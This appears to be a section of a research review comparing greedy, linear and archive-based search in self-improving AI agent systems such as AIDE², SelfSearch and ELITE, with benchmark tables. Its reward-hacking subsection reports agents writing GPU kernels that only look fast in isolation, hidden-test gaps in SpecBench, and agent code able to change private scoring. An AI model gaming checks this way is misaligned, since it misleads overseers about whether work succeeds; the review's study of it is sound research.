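Hyperagents do not always edit their meta agent. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested hyperagents on six games that require exploration, planning or reasoning. The agents could modify all of their code, but none of the 345 changes that survived to the end affected the meta agent. Most altered the task agent's prompts and memory. Unlike in the original experiments, the agents revised themselves after every new game instead of after a large batch of tasks.

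The resulting agents did better on new instances of the same game in five of six cases, but on a different game of the same type in only two of six. This shows that a search with an editable meta agent can still produce narrow improvements. The results measure how well the task agents transfer, so they don't contradict the transfer of meta agents to mathematics grading.

Xu and colleagues then applied the same mechanism to the DeepSeek Harness scaffold and explicitly allowed changes to the meta agent. On one combat game, the scaffold's score rose from 0.751 to 1.326 with a DeepSeek model. With the meta agent fixed, it rose to 1.207, so editing the meta agent accounted for about a fifth of the gain. The hyperagent from the main experiment, which had not edited its meta agent, scored 1.433 on the same game, though it started from a different scaffold.

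Other systems show similarly modest gains when the initial procedure already works. *Skill∞* (2026) describes an agent that improves written instructions for particular tasks. It passed 55.9 percent of its tests with the original improvement procedure and 60.7 percent with a refined one. The refined procedure no longer accepts a revised instruction just because it mentions the failure; a new attempt must make progress on that failure. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the agent that makes the changes fixed lowered the system's score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another.

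## AIDE² and SelfSearch: self-improvement without branching from an archive

Linear search did badly in the experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and on hyperagents, where a bad edit could damage every later version. Two systems from September 2026 improved their agents without branching from an archive. AIDE² always modifies its best agent so far, and SelfSearch always modifies its latest one.

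### Which version AIDE² continues from

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. AIDE² improves a research agent that tries to raise a given program's score on a given measure. In an inner loop, the research agent works on a task until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one solution. In an outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

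Every task has a public score, which the research agent sees as it works, and a private score based on data it never sees. The grade of agent a is the average private score of its submitted solutions x̂_t over T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t^priv(x̂_t).

The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improvements to other agents' scaffolds. Each task has a fixed budget, so an agent can't raise its grade by using more resources.

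AIDE²'s search is greedy rather than linear. The outer-loop agent can read every earlier agent and its grade, but it edits only the agent with the highest grade. AIDE² accepts a rewrite only if it beats that grade, so the last accepted version is always the best one and, as the paper's abstract says, becomes the agent that the next round edits. Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent uses its stored versions in the same way.

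In the main run, a fixed outer-loop agent rewrote a separate agent, so no agent rewrote itself. The outer-loop agent was a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent it rewrote began as a pared-down version of an older Weco design and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The run therefore tests a strong, fixed agent as the designer, a setup that the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations did not include.

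### The eight-day run

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-engineered agent's 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues analyse this run in detail, and it had the most accepted rewrites of the three complete runs. The other two accepted two and four.

Grades vary from run to run, so in a greedy search a lucky grade can make a mediocre rewrite the parent of everything that follows. It also raises the grade that later rewrites must beat. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one noisy comparison can derail the search. Noise can also cause good rewrites to be rejected. Several rejected proposals fell short of the best grade by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is within the noise. The outer-loop agent could still read these proposals, but it could not build on them directly, as a branching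 search could.

Some of the rejected proposals would have given the research agent a search method like those in earlier sections. One added island populations with migration, as in evolutionary program search, and received a grade 0.021 below that of the best agent at the time. Another judged candidate solutions partly by their descendants, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents, and its grade was 0.004 below the best agent's. Each method was implemented only once, so these grades are weak evidence of how well the methods work.

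Although AIDE²'s search for agents stayed greedy, the rewrites it accepted gave the research agent a less greedy, branching search for solutions. The first agent always improved its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work on a task could descend from one draft. The final agent labels its drafts with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses a strategy with an upper-confidence-bound rule, like those the hyperagents wrote for parent selection, and then improves the best solution with that label. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution overall under a different strategy.

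The final agent also reads much less of its own history. The first agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent reads a short summary, plus up to three recurring error messages if at least 15 percent of its attempts have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the first agent's, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, which leaves more of a fixed budget for further attempts. The change fits the earlier finding that a designer did no better, and perhaps worse, when it read a full archive.

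### Results on other benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested three agents from the run on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks in which the agent tries to improve research code. In the fourth benchmark, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent tries to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

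| Benchmark | First agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (%) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent did better than the first on all four tests, and most of the improvement came by step 47. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is less consistent. That lead is about one standard error on MLE-Bench, negligible on FML-Bench, and large on ALE-Bench, where the human-engineered agent did no better than the first agent and so was not a demanding baseline. The weather test is a single task with three runs per agent. Both later agents found nearly the same improvement in every run, while the human-engineered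 agent found a comparable one in at most one run.

The new scaffold also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the new scaffold, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5.

### Reward hacking on GPU kernels

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that the selection benchmark did not contain, in which each agent wrote faster GPU kernels. The agent saw only how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured the speed again.

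The test used 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a training program, and averaged speeds over three runs. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel, when run in isolation, was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original but then either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup.

| Agent | Share of pairs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| First agent | 55% |
| Step 47 | 39% |
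| Step 85 | 32% |
| Human-engineered | 39% |

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 pairs. The fall from 21 to 12 is of borderline statistical significance, and the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is only three pairs. A kernel can also lose its speedup in a real program because the conditions differ, even if the agent used no trick. Since the rate is a share of all 38 pairs, an agent that never made a kernel faster would have a rate of zero.

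Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop never explicitly optimised for less reward hacking. But it selected agents by private scores, and about a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best on public scores. The loop therefore removed some agents that did well only on what they could see, which may have favoured habits that also help with kernels.

The researchers can't say which rewrites reduced the hacking, because they tested only three agents from the run, and five accepted rewrites separate the first agent from the one at step 47. They also didn't test the final agent with individual features removed. One plausible cause of the reduction is a reminder of the private score, added to every prompt for writing code, along with an instruction to write solutions that generalise. Another feature was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution with a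 lucky score, but it never changed which solution the agent chose on the benchmarks where the researchers checked it.

The final agent also contains a patch that stops one task's private scoring script from crashing on every test case when any single case fails. Srikanth and colleagues note that AIDE² repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it, though the repair also helped the agent, because a crash would have lowered its score. The patch shows that code written by the agent could change how the private scoring ran, which would be dangerous if that code were written to cheat.

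A study from the same company, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of search rule does not remove reward hacking. The researchers asked coding agents to build whole programs, such as a database, using visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whether the search was linear, kept the best version so far, or explored a tree. With Codex, keeping the best version produced the largest gap, and with OpenCode, exploring a tree did. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes cases where the agent tried to make a complex program work and failed.

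### A discovered agent as the designer

To test whether the agents had also become better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from step 47 run the outer loop and improve its own code for 50 steps. For comparison, they also had the human-engineered agent improve the same code for 50 steps. Over three runs each, the final grade averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent.

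The discovered agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent. The runs varied too much to show that it was really faster, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say that more runs, with a full evaluation of each final agent, would cost too much.

### SelfSearch: learning from earlier edits

*SelfSearch*, by Yang, Kong and Jo of Seoul National University, presents a search that uses no task scores. An agent that edits its own code has to read unfamiliar files, make changes, and notice and fix errors. Yang and colleagues reason that this work exposes weaknesses that also matter in ordinary coding tasks.

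The starting agent is a modified version of the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each generation, the agent receives records of earlier editing sessions and an editable copy of its code. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls with their results, and its changes. The agent looks through this material for a weakness, changes the code and runs its own checks. The new version then does the next round of editing. A fixed program outside the agent's reach controls the model, enforces the spending limits and keeps the records.

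The search runs two lineages in parallel. The instructions for the "capability" lineage are to create new tools that make up for something the agent does badly, and those for the "adaptive" lineage are to find better ways to change course when a plan fails. Each lineage continues from its own latest version, but both take the two records from the previous generation as input, so a discovery in one can be used in the other.

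In one run with DeepSeek models, the adaptive lineage shortened long search results by keeping only the beginning and end of each line, which could cut out a match in the middle. The capability lineage read the record and centred the excerpt on the match. One generation later, the adaptive lineage reproduced the fault and adopted the repair. Group-Evolving Agents shares discoveries between branches in a similar way, but it chooses parents from an archive based on task results.

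SelfSearch stores every version in an archive, but only so that researchers can evaluate the versions later. Once the search has moved on from a version, that version never becomes a parent again. In this report's terms, SelfSearch is two linear searches with shared records.

### What SelfSearch achieved without scores

Yang and colleagues ran one ten-generation search with each of two model families, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. A stronger model made the edits and a cheaper one solved the tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the starting and last agents in each lineage.

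| Models and benchmark | Starting agent | Capability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT, SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Verified | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

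On average, the two lineages outperformed the starting agent in all six rows, although one agent did slightly worse than the starting agent and another matched it. The GPT search cost $6.52 and the DeepSeek search $4.03. With more reasoning and looser limits, the DeepSeek capability agent solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which equalled the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model.

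The GPT capability lineage in SelfSearch added exact text replacement in the first generation and a way to view selected lines in the second. The Darwin Gödel Machine also found these tools, by testing its agents on benchmarks. The models in SelfSearch are much newer, but the overlap suggests that a capable model can now supply the most obvious missing tools without a score to guide it. The final agents used exact text replacement on more than 70 percent of the benchmark tasks. The GPT agents also developed a tool for reading their editing records but never used it on those tasks.

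The records may matter less than the idea behind SelfSearch implies. Without them, the average score on SWE-bench Verified was 2.1 points lower with GPT and 2.9 lower with DeepSeek, or about three tasks out of 120. Yang and colleagues also shaped the search by refining the instructions over several trial searches. They did this by reading the agents' work, without running benchmarks.

### Linear against archive search

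For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran two searches that did use task scores, one linear and one with an archive. Each made ten revisions, guided by results on the same ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The two searches shared their first revision, and after that the archive search alternated between a random parent and the highest-scoring one. Each search returned the revision with the best score on the ten tasks. The test used the other 110 tasks from their SWE-bench Verified set and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual.

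| Search | GPT, Verified | GPT, Multilingual | DeepSeek, Verified | DeepSeek, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 76.4 | 53.3 | 81.8 | 68.3 |
| Linear | 77.3 | 60.0 | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Archive | 76.4 | 56.7 | 86.4 | 70.0 |
| SelfSearch, capability | 78.2 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 66.7 |
| SelfSearch, adaptive | 75.5 | 58.3 | 87.3 | 73.3 |

Linear search was ahead by one task with GPT on SWE-bench Verified and by two tasks with each model on the multilingual set. Archive search was ahead by five tasks with DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified. In total, the linear and archive agents each solved 255 of 340 tasks.

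Even the five-task lead could easily be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, and the variation persisted even when the models always chose the most likely next word.

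Scores vary more on smaller tests. If the agents in SelfSearch were about as variable, the standard deviation of an agent's score on 110 tasks would be about 3.2 points, and that of the difference between two agents would be about 4.5 points. The archive's lead is also about 4.5 points, or five tasks. By Bjarnason and colleagues' method, reliably detecting a true difference of five points on 110 tasks would take about seven runs of each agent, but Yang and colleagues report one run of each.

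Even if the test were repeated, chance in the search could still affect the results, because each method ran only once per model. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing parents and winners. If one agent solved 80 percent of tasks on average and another 70 percent, the weaker one would match or beat the stronger one on ten tasks about 40 percent of the time.

The comparison is also a weak test of archives in general. Ten revisions leave little time for a low-scoring agent to lead to a better one, whereas one of the low-scoring ancestors in the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared only in round 56. Alternating between random and greedy choices also differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule. The costs differed too. With GPT, the linear search cost $12.35 and the archive search cost $7.53.

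### A single lineage against two archive systems

A later experiment, reported in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), used longer searches and repeated them. It tested a new system, ELITE, which also has no task scores during the search. In each generation, the agent makes seven different edits to separate copies of itself. It then reads the results and combines the compatible changes into one new version. If automatic checks show that the new version doesn't run properly, the old one stays.

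Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, running each three times with the same DeepSeek model and starting agent. The two archive systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. The table gives average percentages of tasks solved.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
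| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | $8 |

The archive systems did slightly better on the 60 tasks that had guided them but barely improved, or got worse, on the other two benchmarks. ELITE improved on all three. Each of its runs beat every run of both archive systems on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot. The pattern was the same with a Qwen model, though each archive system had only one run with it.

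How scores are used may explain this better than the archive does. In a single further run without an archive, Ren and colleagues kept ELITE's seven edits but, instead of combining them, carried forward the one that solved the most of 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Scores rose to 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro but fell to 70.0 and 62.0 percent on the other benchmarks. Selecting repeatedly on a small set of tasks seems to favour changes that suit those tasks.

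A search without scores can also pass through weak versions. When Ren and colleagues later measured the versions from one ELITE run, they found that two of the five accepted updates had lowered the score, but the final agent reached 86.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro. A greedy search would have rejected both updates. ELITE accepted them because it had no scores during the run, and it had no earlier branch to return to if later updates had failed to improve the agent.

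The automatic checks provide some of the protection against bad edits that an archive gives. Without them, ELITE did no better than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, averaging 59.4 percent, and did much worse on the other two benchmarks. The checks catch broken code but not working code that makes the agent worse. Ren and colleagues list the single lineage as a limitation and suggest adding an archive to preserve alternative paths.

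## What an archive adds over greedy improvement

An archive like the one ELITE's developers suggest would use some attempts on weaker agents. To test whether this is worthwhile, researchers would need to run the same model on the same tasks with the same budget, once branching from an archive and once always continuing from the best version. The table shows how close the systems in earlier sections came to this comparison.

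| System | What it keeps | How it picks a parent | Greedy or linear comparison | Equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Every agent | No parent; the designer reads them all | Neither | – |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Every experiment in a stage | A model chooses | Neither | – |
| AlphaEvolve | High-scoring, varied programs | Rule unpublished | Neither | – |
| ShinkaEvolve | A limited set of programs on islands | Favours high scores and few children | Greedy | Not reported |
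| Darwin Gödel Machine | Every agent that can edit code | Favours high scores and few children | Both | No; linear search cost less than half as much |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Every agent | Favours successful branches | Greedy | Equal number of tests |
| Hyperagents | Every agent that runs | Favours high scores and few children | Linear | Equal number of rounds |
| AIDE² | Every agent, for reading only | Takes the best | Greedy itself, with no archive version | – |
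| SelfSearch | Every agent, for later study | Takes the latest | Linear against archive | Equal number of revisions |
| ELITE | One lineage | Takes the latest | Linear against two archive systems | No; $8 against $30 and $45 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine experiment comes closest to showing what an archive adds, but each search ran only once, and greedy search solved just four fewer of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. Studies that compare search rules for research agents and program search provide better-controlled evidence.

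### Search rules and operators on MLE-bench

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separated two parts of a search that most systems change together. The search rule decides which stored solution to work on next, and the operators are routines that turn it into a new solution, for example by drafting a program, fixing a crash or making one improvement. The paper tested different combinations on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, which come from past Kaggle contests. Each run had 24 hours and one GPU, and the measure was the share of runs that would have won a medal.

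They started with AIDE, an earlier agent from Weco AI. AIDE improves the solution with the best validation score, except when it repairs a broken one. Toledo and colleagues kept AIDE's operators and replaced the greedy rule with Monte Carlo tree search. This method starts at the root of the tree and, at each fork, moves from solution u to the child v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c√(log N(u) / N(v)).

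Q(v) is the average score in v's branch, so a solution's value depends partly on its descendants, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. N counts visits, and a larger c makes the search return more often to rarely visited branches. Medal rates were nearly the same at c = 0, 0.25 and 0.75. An evolutionary search with the same operators did no better. Removing AIDE's memory, a running summary of all previous attempts, also made almost no difference.

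Toledo and colleagues then wrote better operators. The new prompts call for simple changes at first and more complex ones once a solution has several children, and they encourage the model to reason for longer. When the model drafts or improves a solution, its prompt includes only the other attempts that started from the same parent. With DeepSeek R1, the new operators raised greedy search's medal rate from 39.8 to 45.5 percent, and tree search with the same operators reached about 47 percent. With OpenAI's o3, greedy search and tree search earned about the same number of medals.

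The operators therefore added nearly six points, and tree search added at most one or two. A later test of the greedy agent, with 20 runs per task, had a standard error of 1.5 points. If the main results were about as precise, the difference between greedy search and tree search would have a standard error of about two points, which is larger than the difference.

Longer runs did not favour tree search. Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment over 90 hours, with ten runs per task. Greedy and tree search improved at a similar rate for about 50 hours, after which tree search's medal rate began to fall. Greedy search's medal rate climbed to about 53 percent before it also declined. Validation scores kept rising while the medal rates fell.

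Toledo and colleagues measured how much unreliable scores hurt each search method by letting the searches use the test scores, which an agent would not normally see. This raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for tree search and by 15 for greedy search with the same operators. Adding these gains to the earlier rates gives about 56 percent for tree search and 60 for greedy search. Branching therefore seems to have helped on these tasks mainly by limiting the damage from misleading scores. If the tasks had been strongly deceptive, tree search should have kept an advantage even with accurate scores.

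Stored solutions were also useful at the end of a search. Submitting the three solutions with the highest validation scores and counting the best result added about ten points. A greedy search can do this too, if it keeps its rejected solutions.

### A reply based on more reliable scores

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation noise confounded the earlier study's finding that advanced search rules bring no gain. The two papers share several authors. In the earlier study, each agent chose how to split its data and reported its own validation score, so a lucky split or a bug could make a poor solution look like the best one. In one case that *AIRA2* describes, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect score, and the search made no further progress.

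The AIRA2 system sets the data split before the search starts, hides the labels from the agents and scores every solution in a separate container. It uses one set of data to guide the search and another to pick the final solution. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, its average rank among human competitors rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When the agents reported their own scores, the average rank was about the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. This supports the claim that noise had stopped earlier agents from benefiting from extra time.

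AIRA2 keeps a population of solutions and picks parents by rank. With N solutions, the one ranked r has a probability proportional to

(N − r + 1)^(1/T).

Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power. In a population of 100, the ten best solutions then get about 47 percent of parent selections and the worse half gets under 2 percent, so mediocre solutions can still become parents but weak ones almost never do.

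The comparison used the same eight GPUs without a population. Each worker started every attempt from scratch, and the system kept the best result.

| Average percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared population, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent attempts, eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Population, one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The shared population's advantage grew with time. After 72 hours, even a single GPU that built on its earlier solutions had almost caught up with eight GPUs that kept starting from scratch. But greedy search also builds on earlier solutions, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not test greedy search under the new evaluation. Their results show that noise could have hidden an advantage of branching in the earlier study, but they do not show that branching has an advantage.

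### A greedy agent against five others

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents, including a greedy one. All six used the same model (GPT-5.4) and code editor, and had 100 experiments per run. Each agent had three runs on each of 18 tasks, which start from published machine-learning code that the agent has to improve. The table gives the average improvement on held-out tests, as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores.

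| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Tree search in stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Greedy, with repair of broken solutions | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Islands and niches | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | Separate linear chains | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. It beat The AI Scientist-v2 on nine tasks, lost on eight and tied on one. This near-tie is little evidence of whether keeping weak versions helps, because The AI Scientist-v2 also picks parents almost greedily. OpenEvolve is a better test, since its database resembles AlphaEvolve's. It produced the most varied programs, but they stayed closest to the starting code, and its average improvement was about a fifth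 lower than Autoresearch's.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, Autoresearch improved the score by only 0.003, compared with 0.093 for OpenEvolve and 0.113 for The AI Scientist-v2. On a privacy task, Autoresearch gained 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small edits help and stalls when few do. When they sorted the tasks this way, Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where many edits help and sixth on tasks where few do. They sorted the tasks after the experiment, so new tasks would be a fairer test.

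Zou and colleagues also built an agent, AdaptiveSearch, that starts out greedy. After a set number of experiments without improvement, it opens several branches from the best candidates it has saved. Its average improvement was 0.208, ahead of all six agents. The lead of 0.015 is small next to the variation between runs, and they tested it on the same tasks they had drawn the idea from. Still, the design uses no compute on exploration while greedy search is working.

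For a fair comparison, Zou and colleagues had to remove each agent's own code editor and some supporting tools, which they acknowledge may understate what the complete systems can do. The agents still differed in their prompts and memory, so the search rule may not explain all the differences in the table.

### Whether variety predicts success

An archive could also help by making a search more varied. Zou and colleagues measured variety by grouping similar programs within a run and dividing the number of groups by the number of valid experiments. This ratio had almost no correlation with the final improvement (0.01). The code's distance from its starting point had a weak positive correlation (0.12), and searches that moved in many different directions did slightly worse. These correlations pool tasks whose typical improvement ranges from almost nothing to about 0.9, so differences between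 tasks could hide an effect within individual tasks.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025), which shares several researchers with the two MLE-bench studies, examined the diversity of agents' ideas instead of the structure of their code. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a later paper on generating research proposals, it found that this diversity predicts an agent's performance on MLE-bench. The two findings need not conflict, because programs that look different can implement the same idea, and a short edit can introduce a new one.

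Even if varied ideas help, a system can get them without branching. Toledo and colleagues' operators encourage variety by showing the model what it has already tried from the same parent, and they work with greedy search. In El and colleagues' experiments on Meta Agent Search, designs made without access to earlier discoveries collectively solved slightly more questions than designs made with the full archive.

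### Baselines that ignore scores

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* whether systems like ShinkaEvolve need elaborate rules for choosing parents. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of this research as an intern there.

The first baseline, random sampling, uses a model to generate many independent programs and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, then prompts the model for the next batch with a random selection of those that ran. Neither baseline uses scores to decide what to build on.

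ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and sequential sampling each had $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and all used models from the Gemini 2.5 family. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had the best result on circle packing, with a total of 2.63598 against 2.63590 for sequential sampling. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so another run could change some of these results.

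The prompt and the problem formulation affected results more than the search method did. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, all three methods reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three reached 0.3482.

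The baselines also did well on practical tasks. With 50 programs per problem, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. On ten Kaggle competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE on six, and random sampling beat it on two. Since AIDE is greedy, this is a rough comparison between greedy and random parent selection, and neither was clearly better. Sequential sampling did better than random sampling, so seeing earlier programs seemed to help. The results are similar to those of the hyperagents trial, in which choosing parents at random produced most of the improvement.

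These experiments show that much of what archive systems achieve may come from a capable model making many attempts. They don't show that greedy search is better than an archive, because neither baseline is greedy. Gideoni and colleagues argue that current systems practise a confined form of open-ended search, because people still choose the problem's formulation, the prompt and the evaluator. A system that could change those might benefit more from exploration, but these experiments did not test one.

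In a further experiment, Gideoni and colleagues used Meta Agent Search, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling to design scaffolds for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each method selected a scaffold using the 2024 problems, and the researchers tested it on the 2025 problems. All three scaffolds' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. A simple majority vote fell by about five points and scored higher on the 2025 problems than any of the scaffolds. The 2025 problems were probably harder, but the scaffolds' larger drop suggests that the searches had selected ones that scored well on the 2024 problems by luck. When the researchers evaluated the scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's beat the one from random sampling in 49 percent of comparisons.

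### How luck inflates the best score

A search that tests many agents and reports the best score will overstate how good that agent is. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each of n = 60 tasks. Its score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard errors above the mean. If a search produced 80 agents that were all exactly this good, the best would therefore appear to be about 16 points better than it is, with a score of 66 percent.

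The true figure is smaller, because all the agents take the same tasks. Part of the 6.5 points is the luck of getting an easy or hard set of tasks, which raises or lowers every score together and gives no agent an advantage over the others. What remains is the chance that an agent solves a task on one attempt and fails it on another. If p_i is the probability of solving task i, the standard error becomes

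√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / n.

A task that the agents always solve, or never solve, adds no random variation to the average score. If agents always solve 20 of the 60 tasks, never solve another 20, and have a 50 percent chance on each of the rest, the average score is still 50 percent but the standard error falls to 3.7 points. The highest score among 80 equally good agents would then be about nine points too high.

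Real coding agents seem to fall between these two cases. The typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench is about 4.3 points when scaled to 60 tasks, which would make the best of 80 agents look ten or eleven points too good. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat greedy search by four tasks, which is less than seven points. But its final selection rule penalises agents with few tests, so its result is probably less inflated than in this example.

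Retesting on new tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its most promising agents, corrects most of the error. If luck made an agent's score 16 points too high on the first 60 tasks, that luck should not carry over to the other 140, so its score on all 200 would be only about five points too high. A nine-point error would shrink to about three. Using only the 140 new tasks would remove the first round's luck completely, although choosing the best of several retested agents would introduce a little new luck.

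Gideoni and colleagues tried a similar remedy in the scaffold experiment. They tested every randomly sampled design a few times, then tested the top fifth more thoroughly. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every design thoroughly. It found a better scaffold, about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. The designs were sampled independently, so this improvement came from better testing alone. Neither ShinkaEvolve nor Meta Agent Search, which both use an archive, had found a scaffold this good.

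A lucky score can also lead a greedy search to reject better agents, as with AIDE². In the example with 20 even-odds tasks, suppose the best agent's recorded score is nine points too high. A new agent that is really five points better would beat that score only about 14 percent of the time. If the system retested both agents, the new one would win about 83 percent of the time. An archive would keep the new agent whether or not it beat the recorded score.

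### When branching is worth its cost

The best evidence from controlled studies that archives help on deceptive problems comes from tasks where Autoresearch stalled and broader searches made progress. However, an agent can also get past a plateau by making a larger change to its best version. Testing larger edits against branching from weaker versions, starting from the point where a greedy search stalls, would show whether the weaker versions were needed.

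When scores are noisy, a system can either test its agents more thoroughly or branch from several of them. Retesting is practical if a test takes seconds. On benchmarks that take much longer to run, such as SWE-bench, it could make more sense to keep several agents whose quality is uncertain and learn about them from their descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.

The risk that an edit will break the agent is a weaker reason to branch, because recovery requires only one earlier version that works, and greedy search always has one. It is a reason to store earlier versions, but not to use weak ones as parents.

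An archive is more likely to help in a longer search. Suppose a search devotes half its attempts to weaker agents, and one in 20 of those attempts leads to something better than greedy search would have found. A ten-attempt search gives up five attempts at improving the best agent for a 23 percent chance of at least one such success. With 80 attempts, the chance is 87 percent. Short comparisons, such as the ten-revision test in SelfSearch, may therefore understate the value of archives. Search length does not explain why greedy search finished ahead in the 90-hour experiment by Toledo and colleagues, though unreliable scores affected that experiment.

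Stronger models may need fewer stepping stones. If a model can write a good editing tool almost at once, as in SelfSearch, there is less to gain from keeping a clumsy early version. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can develop other agents, reports that weaker developers settled early on a minimal design and stopped improving it, while successful ones did more work between evaluations and used the evaluator sparingly. Branching might help the weaker developers, but the successful ones avoided getting stuck another way.

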